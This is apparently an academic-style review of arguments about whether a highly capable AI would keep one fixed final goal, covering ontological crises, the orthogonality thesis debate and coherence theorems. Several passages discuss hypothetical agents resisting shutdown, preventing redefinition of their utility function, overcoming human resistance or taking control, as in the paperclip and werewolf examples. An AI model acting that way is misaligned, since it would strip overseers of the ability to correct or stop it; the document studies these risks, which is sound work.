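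The results count against using straight-line distance as a guide, or any other measure of progress that ignores the detours a problem requires. But reaching the target was still the final test of success, and the program had to check whether each robot had done so to know when to stop. The successful robots typically went straight through the maze rather than wandering in search of novelty. The experiments compare ways of finding a capable agent, and they provide little evidence about how many goals the agent itself should have.

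Novelty search also worked partly because the maze was small and closed. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, a robot could do something new just by wandering into a slightly different patch of empty space. Novelty search's success rate fell to 5%, not significantly better than the 2% for robots rewarded for nearness to the goal. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search is "not a panacea".

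The researchers had also decided in advance what counted as new. They compared robots by where they finished, a sensible choice in a maze. When they instead treated robots that finished equally far from the target as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. The search depended on a human judgement about which differences were relevant. This supports Heylighen's emphasis on relevance, but it doesn't show that relevance has to come from competing values.

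### One final goal and many habits

The argument succeeds against an exhaustive maximiser, an agent that compares all possible plans by their effect on its goal. No such agent could function in the real world, however fast its hardware. Anyone who predicts a superintelligence's behaviour by asking which of all possible plans would produce the most paperclips is describing a machine that nobody can build.

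It is much less clear that the argument works against an agent with one final goal and many learned habits. *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023) presents a model in which habitual skills help carry out goal-directed behaviour. It accepts that goal-directed behaviour is more exposed to the frame problem than habit is, because goals can be so varied and complex, and offers the combination as a possible solution. It leaves open where the goals come from. An agent built this way could leave most of its choices to habit and consult its final goal only when comparing a few serious plans.

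If checking every thought against the goal makes an agent less creative, an agent that understood this would have reason to check less often. It might even explore for the sake of novelty. It would still have the same final goal, and exploration would be an instrumental goal.

The misspecified-objective worry holds if the agent gets past the obstacles that matter, including human resistance, more often than people can stop it. It doesn't have to remove every conceivable obstacle. People build dams and run airlines without listing everything that could go wrong, and they deal with surprises as they come. Heylighen gives separate reasons to doubt that extra intelligence would provide so much power, such as the unpredictability of markets and societies, but these would limit an agent with many values just as much.

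Which actions an agent's habits exclude may matter more than how many habits it has. Heylighen imagines asking a very capable language model to design a system that maximises paperclip production. He puts the chance that it would suggest using human flesh at zero, because nothing in ordinary human writing points that way. Zero is too strong, since he also explains that the model chooses its words partly at random, and whether current agents avoid harmful steps has to be tested by experiment. Still, habits learned from human writing will probably reflect some human scruples. AlphaZero learned its habits from the results of games, so it rules out moves that tend to lose but will sacrifice its queen if that looks likely to win.

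## Whether learning and reflection would change an agent's final goal

An agent with one final goal and many useful habits could still lose that goal as it came to understand the world better. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a general intelligence may well do so. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance, as a self-driving car does. Philosophers usually reserve the word for an agent that can choose its own goals, and Totschnig thinks a machine could be autonomous in this stronger sense too. He therefore rejects the finality argument that a rational agent would keep its final goal.

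Totschnig admits that defenders of the finality argument have plausible answers to the most obvious objections. People do change what they live for, but perhaps only because evolution and society have left them with a jumble of drives and no truly final goal. Turning the universe into paperclips may seem mad only to creatures like us. Totschnig's own objection is to the argument's assumption that what an agent wants is entirely separate from what it believes. Present-day machines seem to fit this assumption, since engineers could also program a self-driving car to knock over stop signs. But such a car can learn only about road traffic, whereas a general intelligence would keep revising its whole picture of the world. He argues that this could change both what its goal means and whether it accepts the goal.

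### What counts as a paperclip

People state goals in words, and what the words mean depends on a picture of the world. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, shows that the phrase "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips too small to hold any paper, or clips in a computer simulation. It also leaves open whether something is still a paperclip once the machine has used up all the paper, and everyone who might have clipped it, to make more. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the machine has a reason to stop well short of converting the universe. Petersen thinks this would make the machine considerably less threatening, though it might keep only as many people as it needed to clip paper.

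Totschnig allows that a designer might avoid the problem by giving the object's exact alloy, shape and size and leaving out its use, but he thinks even this would not fix the meaning forever. The official definition of the metre refers to light, a vacuum and the second, and these terms depend on theories that could turn out to be wrong or confused. He asks what we would do today with an instruction about phlogiston or the aether, substances that scientists no longer believe exist.

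Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things released a substance called phlogiston. Suppose they had built a machine to keep the amount of phlogiston in a city's air as low as possible. If the machine then learned modern chemistry, it could decide that phlogiston doesn't exist, so every outcome scores the same and it has no reason to act. It could decide that the chemists' real concern was smoke, and put out fires. Or it could notice that they called oxygen "dephlogisticated air" and pump the city full of oxygen, which would make fires much worse.

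Totschnig compares this choice to the long dispute over how to read a political constitution. The machine could read the instruction as its authors understood it, but then nobody could carry it out. Or it could read the instruction as they would have understood it if they had known what we know, but then it would have to guess what they would have wanted. Either way, the result would be quite different from what they had in mind.

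### Carrying a goal into a new world model

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's picture of the world changes so much that the terms of its goal no longer fit it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it would then be unable to score anything with its old utility function.

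A designer could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it adopts. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because people want the agent to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. He instead looks for a way to translate the goal.

His method applies to models with a limited number of states. It looks for two maps between the old model and the new one. The first, φ, takes each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, with a probability for each, and the second goes back. The maps are good if either model can be used in place of the other. For example, the agent should be able to predict what an action will do in the new model by translating its present state into the old model, making the prediction there and translating the answer back. The method measures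 how far such predictions, and predictions of what the agent will see, differ from the correct ones. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. It then adjusts both maps to minimize the total.

The utility of a new state s is the average utility of the old states t that it maps to, weighted by probability:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

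De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent at first believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers it has five. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. The table shows the best map from ten runs of his program. The last column adds an invented goal for comparison.

| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old second cell from the left |
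|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent stands in new cell 5 and steps left. The map takes new cell 5 to old cell 4, and the old model predicts a move to old cell 3. Translating old cell 3 back gives new cell 4 with probability about 0.72 and new cell 3 with probability about 0.28. The correct answer is new cell 4, so the translation is fairly good but imperfect.

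The goal of standing at the right end is preserved completely, which is easier because the agent can see when it is there. The invented goal of being in the old second cell is preserved less well. An agent with that goal would now give the middle of the corridor half of the full value, and its old goal doesn't determine whether it should. Even with the right end, de Blanc concedes that someone might conceivably want the agent to stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than expected. He describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

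New scientific theories usually keep the successful predictions of the theories they replace, so goals about familiar, observable things should mostly carry over. People who learn quantum physics still know what a warm room is. Goals are more likely to become unclear when they concern things the agent can't observe directly, or situations that have never come up before. For example, a paperclip-making machine that could rebuild the world might have to decide what to do when there is no paper left, a question that never comes up in running a paperclip factory.

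### Whether a reinterpreted goal is a new goal

A defender of the finality argument can reply that the goal nominally stays the same in all these cases, since the machine is still trying to maximise paperclips, as it was at the start. Totschnig answers that we learn very little from this about what the machine will do. Human beings have produced a great variety of worldviews, and a superhuman machine's could be stranger than any of them, so nobody can predict how it will interpret its goal. For practical purposes, he thinks, a machine that reinterprets its goal as it learns is deciding for itself what to pursue.

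Sometimes this description seems wrong. A collector who wants genuine Vermeers and learns that one of her paintings is a forgery still wants Vermeers. Likewise, if "paperclip" already has a definite meaning for the machine and it only learns which objects qualify, its goal has not changed. But a new world model may leave several readings of "paperclip" open. The old utility function then gives no scores to the new states, so the machine can't work out which reading would best serve its present goal. The finality argument assumes that it can, so Totschnig has found a real gap in that argument.

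Totschnig has not established that the gap is large, and he calls his judgement of how far a goal would shift "inherently speculative". A shift would not necessarily favour people either, since a machine could use up a great deal of metal on almost any reading of "paperclip". Totschnig notes that Bostrom foresaw ontological crises. Bostrom hoped that a machine might come to understand its final goal better in a benign way, but he left open how to bring this about.

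### How a machine could learn its final goal

Petersen offers a reason to expect a benign shift. Any complex goal has too many details for programmers to specify in advance, so the machine must learn what its final goal is. But learning requires a standard of correctness. If the machine corrects its goal by a further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no further standard, the correction is arbitrary. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma".

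People nevertheless seem to learn better final goals. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think his values have changed and he is better for it. One could say that he wanted happiness from the start and has found a better means to it. But "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of is hard to distinguish from choosing a new goal.

Petersen proposes that a machine could use coherence to work out its goal. It could adjust its beliefs and the possible versions of its goal until they fit together, keeping all of them open to revision. For instance, it could not coherently aim to make paperclips from a material it believes does not exist. Petersen thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide learning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

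Petersen argues that coherence also rules out some goals that Bostrom would allow. Bostrom says that Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays could be a superb planner. Petersen discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of this character, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will cancel on the day, so she would have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her goals seem to change twice a week, and by Bostrom's own account a good planner tries to stop its goals from changing. This is a good objection to Hortense, but it does not apply to a paperclip maximiser, whose goal is the same every day.

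A machine could be coherent without being kind. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. To get from coherence to ethics, Petersen argues from software's ability to copy and rewrite itself. A machine that does this will see no sharp line between its own later versions and separate descendants with the same goal, and it will direct them all towards its own goals. It will also see that its designers directed it towards theirs, so it will treat their intentions as part of what its goal means. The designers of a paperclip-making machine, for example, wanted paperclips that somebody could use. Other people influenced the designers in the same way, so the machine will end up trying to make everyone's goals cohere. Petersen thinks that this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

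The step from descendants back to designers is hard to accept, because a machine could know what its designers wanted and treat it as only a fact about its past. People who learn that natural selection favoured desires that led to more children do not usually conclude that they should have as many children as possible. Petersen could answer that a machine still working out its goal has to get the details from somewhere, but it could choose details that make the goal easier to achieve. He presents the argument as devil's advocacy and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He adds that if a simple, exactly specified goal could drive a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble".

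### Whether a final goal needs a justification

Totschnig is more confident in his argument about validity, which he considers incontrovertible. He argues that a general intelligence would understand what goals are as well as what its own goal means. It would know that a goal gets its authority from some value the goal is meant to further, and that a goal without such a basis is "irrelevant and moot". It would therefore adopt only a goal that seemed valid given the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from an agent's evolution or from its own will. Whichever view is right, Totschnig expects that a general intelligence would change its original goal once it found values in that source.

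His account of goals fits instrumental goals well. Someone who is saving for a holiday has no more reason to save if the trip becomes impossible and she wants nothing else. But an agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, so asking what further value the goal serves already treats it as instrumental. If every goal needs support from a higher value, the highest value needs support too. The chain must either go on forever or stop at something the agent accepts without further reason, and Totschnig has not shown why it couldn't stop at paperclips. (If values worked like a higher-level utility function, as Dennis observes, the function at the top would simply be the final goal.)

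Totschnig could reply that an agent that understands what a reason is will see that its programming gives it no reason to make paperclips. The agent may see this and still make paperclips.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also expect a general intelligence to question its goals. They examine the argument that AI could wipe out humanity, which they reconstruct from two premises:

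- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about superintelligence, it means general intelligence, the kind people have, but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

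Müller and Cannon argue that the argument still fails if "intelligence" keeps one meaning throughout. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, so we should expect a far more intelligent machine to be able to do the same. If the machine has only instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how it would become dangerous. AlphaZero plays superhuman chess but represents nothing beyond the board. To threaten anyone, a game-playing machine would have to consider facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that could do this wouldn't also consider whether winning matters.

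They list thoughts that a superintelligent Go player could supposedly have, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and thoughts it supposedly could not, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They find this distinction arbitrary. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

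Müller and Cannon's general does not quite show what they need, because giving up a battle to win the war is still instrumental reasoning. A general who began to wonder whether her side deserved to win would help their case more. Some generals may have wondered this, but they already had other commitments, such as family and conscience, before they went to war. People revise their goals, but they have many and can criticise one in the light of the others. Müller and Cannon have not established that an agent with only one final goal would do the same. They accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

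### Judging a goal by the goal one has

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could, and sometimes would, reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would need a criterion for judging the result. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems would judge each goal by how many paperclips it would lead to. It would therefore nearly always keep its goal, except when it faced the kinds of threats and bargains that Miller and colleagues described.

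The agents that Everitt and colleagues call realistic use their current goal to judge any change to it. This protects the goal only from changes that the agent chooses. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes a machine that periodically redefines its utility function as human values change. The redefinition is built into the machine and happens whether or not it serves the present goal, so the usual proof that an agent will preserve its goal does not apply. Like other realistic agents, though, the machine might try to prevent the next redefinition.

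Häggström answers the list of thoughts by distinguishing between considering a claim and concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can, but it would reject the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would make it less likely to be fooled. One of the thoughts supposedly closed to the Go player is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. For an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer games won. If the killing would not affect the number of wins, the claim is false, and a superintelligence would see that.

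This answer works only if words like "better" and "utility" always refer to the agent's own goal. Häggström therefore also considers a meaning independent of that goal, such as the total pleasure minus suffering in the world. The machine could then agree that killing everyone would reduce the total, but it would have no reason to care, because it wants to win at Go.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips could not switch to a worthier goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. Anyone could redescribe any change of goal this way, so the reply does not help predict what a particular machine will do. Häggström himself later found "a bit of circularity" in it. The reply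 assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of this kind, which he has not established.

### Whether a belief about what is good can move an agent

Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and go on making paperclips. Kant held that more rational beings have better moral insight and a stronger motivation to act on it. The orthogonality thesis is easier to defend if Hume was right, though Bostrom says it does not depend on Hume's theory.

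Häggström lists three things that would all have to be true for morality to stop the paperclip maximiser:

- Objective moral truths exist (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (cognitivism, as he uses the word).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (internalism).

Häggström calls the combination of moral realism, cognitivism and internalism the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If someone gave realism a 60% chance, cognitivism 60% if realism is true, and internalism 60% if both are true, all three would have about a 22% chance of being true together. Häggström is sceptical of the combination, but he grants that, if true, it would defeat most of his argument.

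The form of internalism he describes is very demanding. According to Müller and Cannon, several traditions in ethics hold that really knowing an action is right provides motivation to do it. This allows for someone who knows she should keep a promise, has some motivation to keep it and breaks it anyway. To stop the paperclip maximiser, the motivation would have to outweigh its desire for paperclips.

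The Tall Order would not necessarily save humanity either. If the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have a moral reason to turn all matter, including human brains, into whatever produced pleasure most efficiently. Müller and Cannon also accept that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was ethically best.

People can believe in moral truths without expecting them to change how a machine behaves. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, a self-described moral realist grants that a paperclip maximiser could work out that making paperclips is wrong, but asks why this would make it act differently.

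In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis without taking a position on moral realism. He asks which agents could exist, and allows exceptions much like Bostrom's. Part of his case rests on an "Oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world, including the likely results of actions. If people could build an Oracle, they could connect it to a less intelligent AI with any goal they liked. That AI would query the Oracle about each possible action and choose the one that best served its goal. Together the two systems would plan like a superintelligence, whatever the Oracle knew about ethics.

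Someone who thinks that moral knowledge always governs action could reply that the Oracle would refuse to help with a bad goal. But then nobody could build a superintelligence that simply answered questions accurately, which is difficult to believe. Müller and Cannon could object that Armstrong has defended only the instrumental version of the thesis, because he uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency at achieving goals. But his definition of a superhuman AI requires it to beat the best human at almost every task, which would presumably include arguing about ethics. Such an AI might explain better than any philosopher why paperclips don't matter and still have the goal of making them.

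Armstrong has not shown that such agents are likely. He does argue against the idea that all human-designed superintelligences would end up with one of a few goals, on the grounds that designers who saw this coming would try to prevent it. But *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his opponents need only a far weaker claim, that some goals are much more likely than others.

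A contributor to the online discussion suggests AIXI-tl as a counterexample to Müller and Cannon. AIXI-tl is a mathematically defined agent with a stable goal. It would be superintelligent, but it needs too much computing power for anyone to build. Another contributor replies that AIXI-tl can't reason about its goals at all. An agent that never asks whether its goal is worth having could clearly keep it. Totschnig, Müller and Cannon have not established that an agent that did ask would change its goal because of the answer, nor have Häggström and Armstrong established that such an agent could keep its goal.

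An agent might also be able to keep any of several goals after thinking them through. One contributor imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent without changing sides, because their preferences for their countries came from history rather than logic. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes a similar possibility in which a machine's starting goal would determine which of several stable goals it reached.

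Even if reflection led every machine to a good goal, that reflection might come too late. Another contributor imagines a machine that destroys all life and fills the galaxies with supercomputers to prove every possible theorem about Go. About 30 million years later, it reflects on this goal and decides that Go doesn't matter.

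## Whether a highly capable agent must have one fixed goal at all

Häggström's paperclip maximiser judges every alternative goal by the goal it already has. A critic can reject the assumption that it has one by denying structure, the claim that a capable agent has one overriding goal.

People who expect highly capable agents to have one fixed goal often rely on coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be led into a sure loss, so a clever agent would not choose that way.

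### The money pump

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019). There is nothing wrong with liking onions more than pineapple, or the reverse. But suppose an agent prefers an onion pizza (A) to a pineapple one (B), B to a mushroom one (C), and C to A. It will pay $1 to swap any pizza for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader makes it three offers:

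| Offer | The agent gives up | It receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

The agent has its original pizza back and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

A superintelligent agent would presumably notice that it was paying for nothing and stop. Defenders of coherence arguments also claim that an agent can avoid every such loss only if it acts as though it maximises the expected value of some utility function. Many add that such an agent would pursue goals in the world, gather resources and resist being changed.

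### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem that people cite most often here is the one by von Neumann and Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, such as a 30% chance of rain and a 70% chance of sun. It assumes four things about the agent:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
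- *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when everything else in the two lotteries is the same.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. No outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering.

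An agent can be viewed as maximising expected utility if and only if it meets all four conditions. The utilities come from the agent's own choices. We can set the utility of its favourite outcome at 1 and its least favourite at 0. If it is indifferent between a third outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the favourite and a 30% chance of the least favourite, the third outcome has a utility of 0.7.

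This makes an agent's preferences much easier to describe. With 100 outcomes, there are 4,950 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but 100 numbers are enough to determine every choice.

The theorem itself doesn't mention sure losses, and it doesn't restrict what the agent cares about. A utility function can give weight to dogs, diamonds and twenty other things, so an agent can meet all four conditions without pursuing a single thing, as a paperclip maximiser does. Because the theorem describes preferences at one time, an agent could also meet the conditions today with one utility function and next year with another.

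### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objects that maximising a utility function is too easy. Suppose we know what an agent would do in every possible situation. We can then reuse the scoring that lets a designer reward any behaviour. Let h be the entire history so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

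A robot that lies on the floor and twitches in a set pattern isn't trying to bring anything about, but it perfectly maximises a utility function that gives one point for each correct twitch. If the pattern has 1,000 twitches, the robot scores 1,000, and a robot that missed one would score 999.

Shah concludes that we cannot infer from coherence alone whether a system will pursue a goal in the world. He objects only to inferring that a system will pursue such a goal from its intelligence. He treats the claim that people are likely to build goal-directed machines as a separate argument.

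His construction works because it counts whole histories as outcomes. The pizza agent could be defended the same way, since it might have wanted to hold each pizza in turn. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a more ordinary case. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't tricked her, because she wanted the trip. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agrees with Shah but calls the issue more complex than he suggests.

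An agent that cares only about how things end up can't excuse a losing series of trades by saying it enjoyed them. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* by johnswentworth (2024) assumes that the agent's values concern the state at some final time, and that the present state and the agent's action completely determine the next state. If such an agent ends with the same pizza and $3 less, it has done badly unless it prefers having less money. But restricting values to the final state is an extra assumption, and it excludes a lot of what people value. Someone who cares about keeping a promise, for example, cares about what she said last year as well as about how things end up.

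Readers of Shah's post also wondered whether a twitching robot might be dangerous after all, since a robot trying to twitch as much as possible should gather resources to avoid breaking down. Shah replied that his robot isn't trying to maximise its twitches. Its motors could be wired to a random number generator, and when it breaks it will lie still. We can describe the robot with a utility function, but the function plays no part in making it move.

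In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. That connection may lie in the length of the utility function's description. Shah's function for the robot is about as long as a list of its twitches and predicts nothing more. "The number of paperclips" is short, and it helps to predict what a paperclip maximiser would do in a factory it has never seen. Perhaps an agent has a goal to the extent that a short utility function predicts a lot of its behaviour. Even so, the theorem gives no reason to expect capable agents to have goals in this sense.

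### Pressure towards coherence

Training might give a capable agent consistent preferences. One critic of Shah's post argued that reinforcement learning usually scores a system on later outcomes, so a system that traded in circles would score lower than one that didn't. Training would remove both the circular trading and any preference for it. Evolution did something similar, which is why most animals behave as if they ranked their desires.

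Another commenter agreed with this argument but pointed out that it isn't a coherence argument. It adds the premise that outcomes matter to the agent, and the support for that premise comes from how developers train their systems. Shah himself later decided that deep reinforcement learning was more likely to lead to very capable AI than he had thought, which made him think goal-directed systems were more likely too.

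The same commenter imagined a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market who don't care about ending up with a lot of pretend money but all want the prices to show funny numbers. They would leave easy profits everywhere, and no theorem would require them to stop. The reply was that these students would soon run out of money, and the coherent traders would then dominate the market. That seems right if players need money to keep playing, but it is less clear for an AI system whose owners pay for its electricity however it trades.

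Grace defends a modest version of the coherence argument. She grants that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. She also thinks the agent's internal workings matter. She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is happy to sit and talk. The second is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle their argument.

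Her example of an AI system is an assistant that buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by accepting a deal that allows visits only in the evening. It now pays $6 for something no better than it had for $5. If the assistant actually cares about gym access and its owner's money, and has merely weighed them differently each time, it is wasting something it values, even though an outsider could invent a utility function that fits its choices. That gives it a reason to weigh them consistently. Its designers have a similar reason to correct it, and if nobody does, more coherent rivals may beat it.

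Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to resemble its old self. If it was once indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will also waste less effort. An incoherent agent is like a company that rotates between three chief executives with different plans and spends much of its effort undoing its own work. She therefore thinks agents usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent.

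But she doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Human beings have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and haven't managed it. One of her examples is the Allais paradox. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u is utility and nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires

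u(1 million) > 0.89 u(1 million) + 0.10 u(5 million),

which simplifies to 0.11 u(1 million) > 0.10 u(5 million). The second choice requires the opposite. People go on choosing this way even though it violates independence.

Grace warns against inferring too much from this about machines, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took evolution a very long time. She also leaves open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, always want to become coherent.

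### Gaps in an agent's preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that coherence arguments fail because they can't justify completeness, even though it seems the least objectionable of the four conditions, since an agent faced with two options has to do something.

Thornley's argument concerns options that an agent can't rank, like the careers in music and medicine that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, even when you add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. If she were indifferent instead, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg.

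She prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A) but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them, so no utility function can represent her preferences.

A trader might try to exploit this by offering her B in exchange for A+. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may accept. He then offers her A in exchange for B, and she may accept again. If she makes both trades, she ends up with the egg but not the dollar, when she could have kept both.

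The pizza agent's preferences pushed it into every trade, but hers don't, so she can avoid the loss by following a rule never to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A+, she refuses A and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred A to B.

Thornley shows that the rule will never force her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance what the trader will offer, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. At least one of them, say Z, is not worse than X, because otherwise she would have foreseen this and kept X. The rule could force her to act against a preference only if she preferred Y to Z but the rule forbade Y for being worse than X. But then she would prefer X to Y and Y to Z, so by transitivity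 she would prefer X to Z, which contradicts the assumption that Z is not worse than X.

If Thornley is right, an agent can avoid sure losses of this kind without having a utility function over the things it trades. He reviews the theorems people usually cite and finds none that proves otherwise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes completeness, and so does the complete class theorem, which is about avoiding strategies that do worse than another in some circumstances and better in none. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses from bets, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money pumps for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, but his pumps for the other three depend on completeness.

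A commenter objected to Thornley's title and offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose that an agent would pay a definite amount, possibly negative, to move from any possible world to any other, and that no round trip loses it money. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1, or the round trip would be a money pump. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than proving that the agent maximises expected utility. As the commenter acknowledged, the theorem also assumes completeness, because every pair of worlds has an amount, and assumes that those amounts don't change over time.

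The woman's choices under her rule depend on what she has turned down, so no fixed ranking of eggs and albums predicts them. After she turns down A+, she reliably keeps the album when someone offers her the egg, and one could argue that the rule has given her a new preference for the album. But if she had started with the album and a dollar and given them up for the egg, the same rule would have made her keep the egg when someone offered her the album.

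Shah's construction would still give the agent in Thornley's case a utility function over her whole history, as it would any agent. This doesn't conflict with Thornley's claim, because Shah's function describes her behaviour after the fact, while Thornley asks whether a utility function represents her preferences between the options. If histories count as outcomes, having a utility function requires almost nothing of an agent. If they don't, Thornley's case shows that an agent can lack one and still avoid the trap.

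Some of Thornley's critics think completeness is reasonable anyway. One challenged him to describe a highly intelligent, economically useful system that lacks it and doesn't seem very stupid. This is a fair demand, because an agent could avoid sure losses and still miss a lot of opportunities.

### Goals that change with the moon

Even a complete set of preferences might not last. In 2022, someone asked on LessWrong why people assume that advanced AI systems would optimise for fixed goals. Human beings don't seem to have an outer layer that holds one goal constant while other thinking serves it, so it's unclear why a machine would have one. The finality argument explains why an agent with such a layer would protect it, but not how the agent would come to have it.

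One answer used the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice and werewolf-Alice want very different things, so one turns a switch on and the other turns it off again. If each pays $1 to do so, Alice loses $2 a month, even though her preferences may be perfectly coherent in each form.

Human-Alice and her werewolf self each have a reason to end the switching between their goals. Human-Alice could chain up the werewolf, find a cure, or brainwash her other self. Or the two could agree to become a single agent with a goal that combines both of theirs. They can reach a stable goal without starting from one, because each can see that a stable goal would be better, though they disagree about which.

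Whether human-Alice and the werewolf fight or compromise depends on how likely human-Alice is to win. Suppose the tug-of-war gives her 30 units of what she values each month, a compromise would give her 50, and complete control would give her 80. If she tries to take control and fails, the tug-of-war continues. If she succeeds with probability p, the expected value of trying is 80p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 50p, which is more than 50 only if p is above 0.4. Either a compromise or a successful takeover would give Alice a more stable goal, but after a takeover that goal would include nothing the werewolf wanted.

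The contributor who told this story attributed the wider idea to Yudkowsky. On his view, an AI system's goals may start out unstable and become more stable through training or self-modification, because an agent with stable goals has more influence over the future. The outer layer could therefore form without anyone building it on purpose.

The story assumes that each side of Alice knows the other exists, plans beyond the next full moon and can do something lasting about the other. A system whose behaviour only varied from task to task might have none of these abilities. Conflict would then waste effort, but no part of the system would be able to end it.

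### A mixture of values

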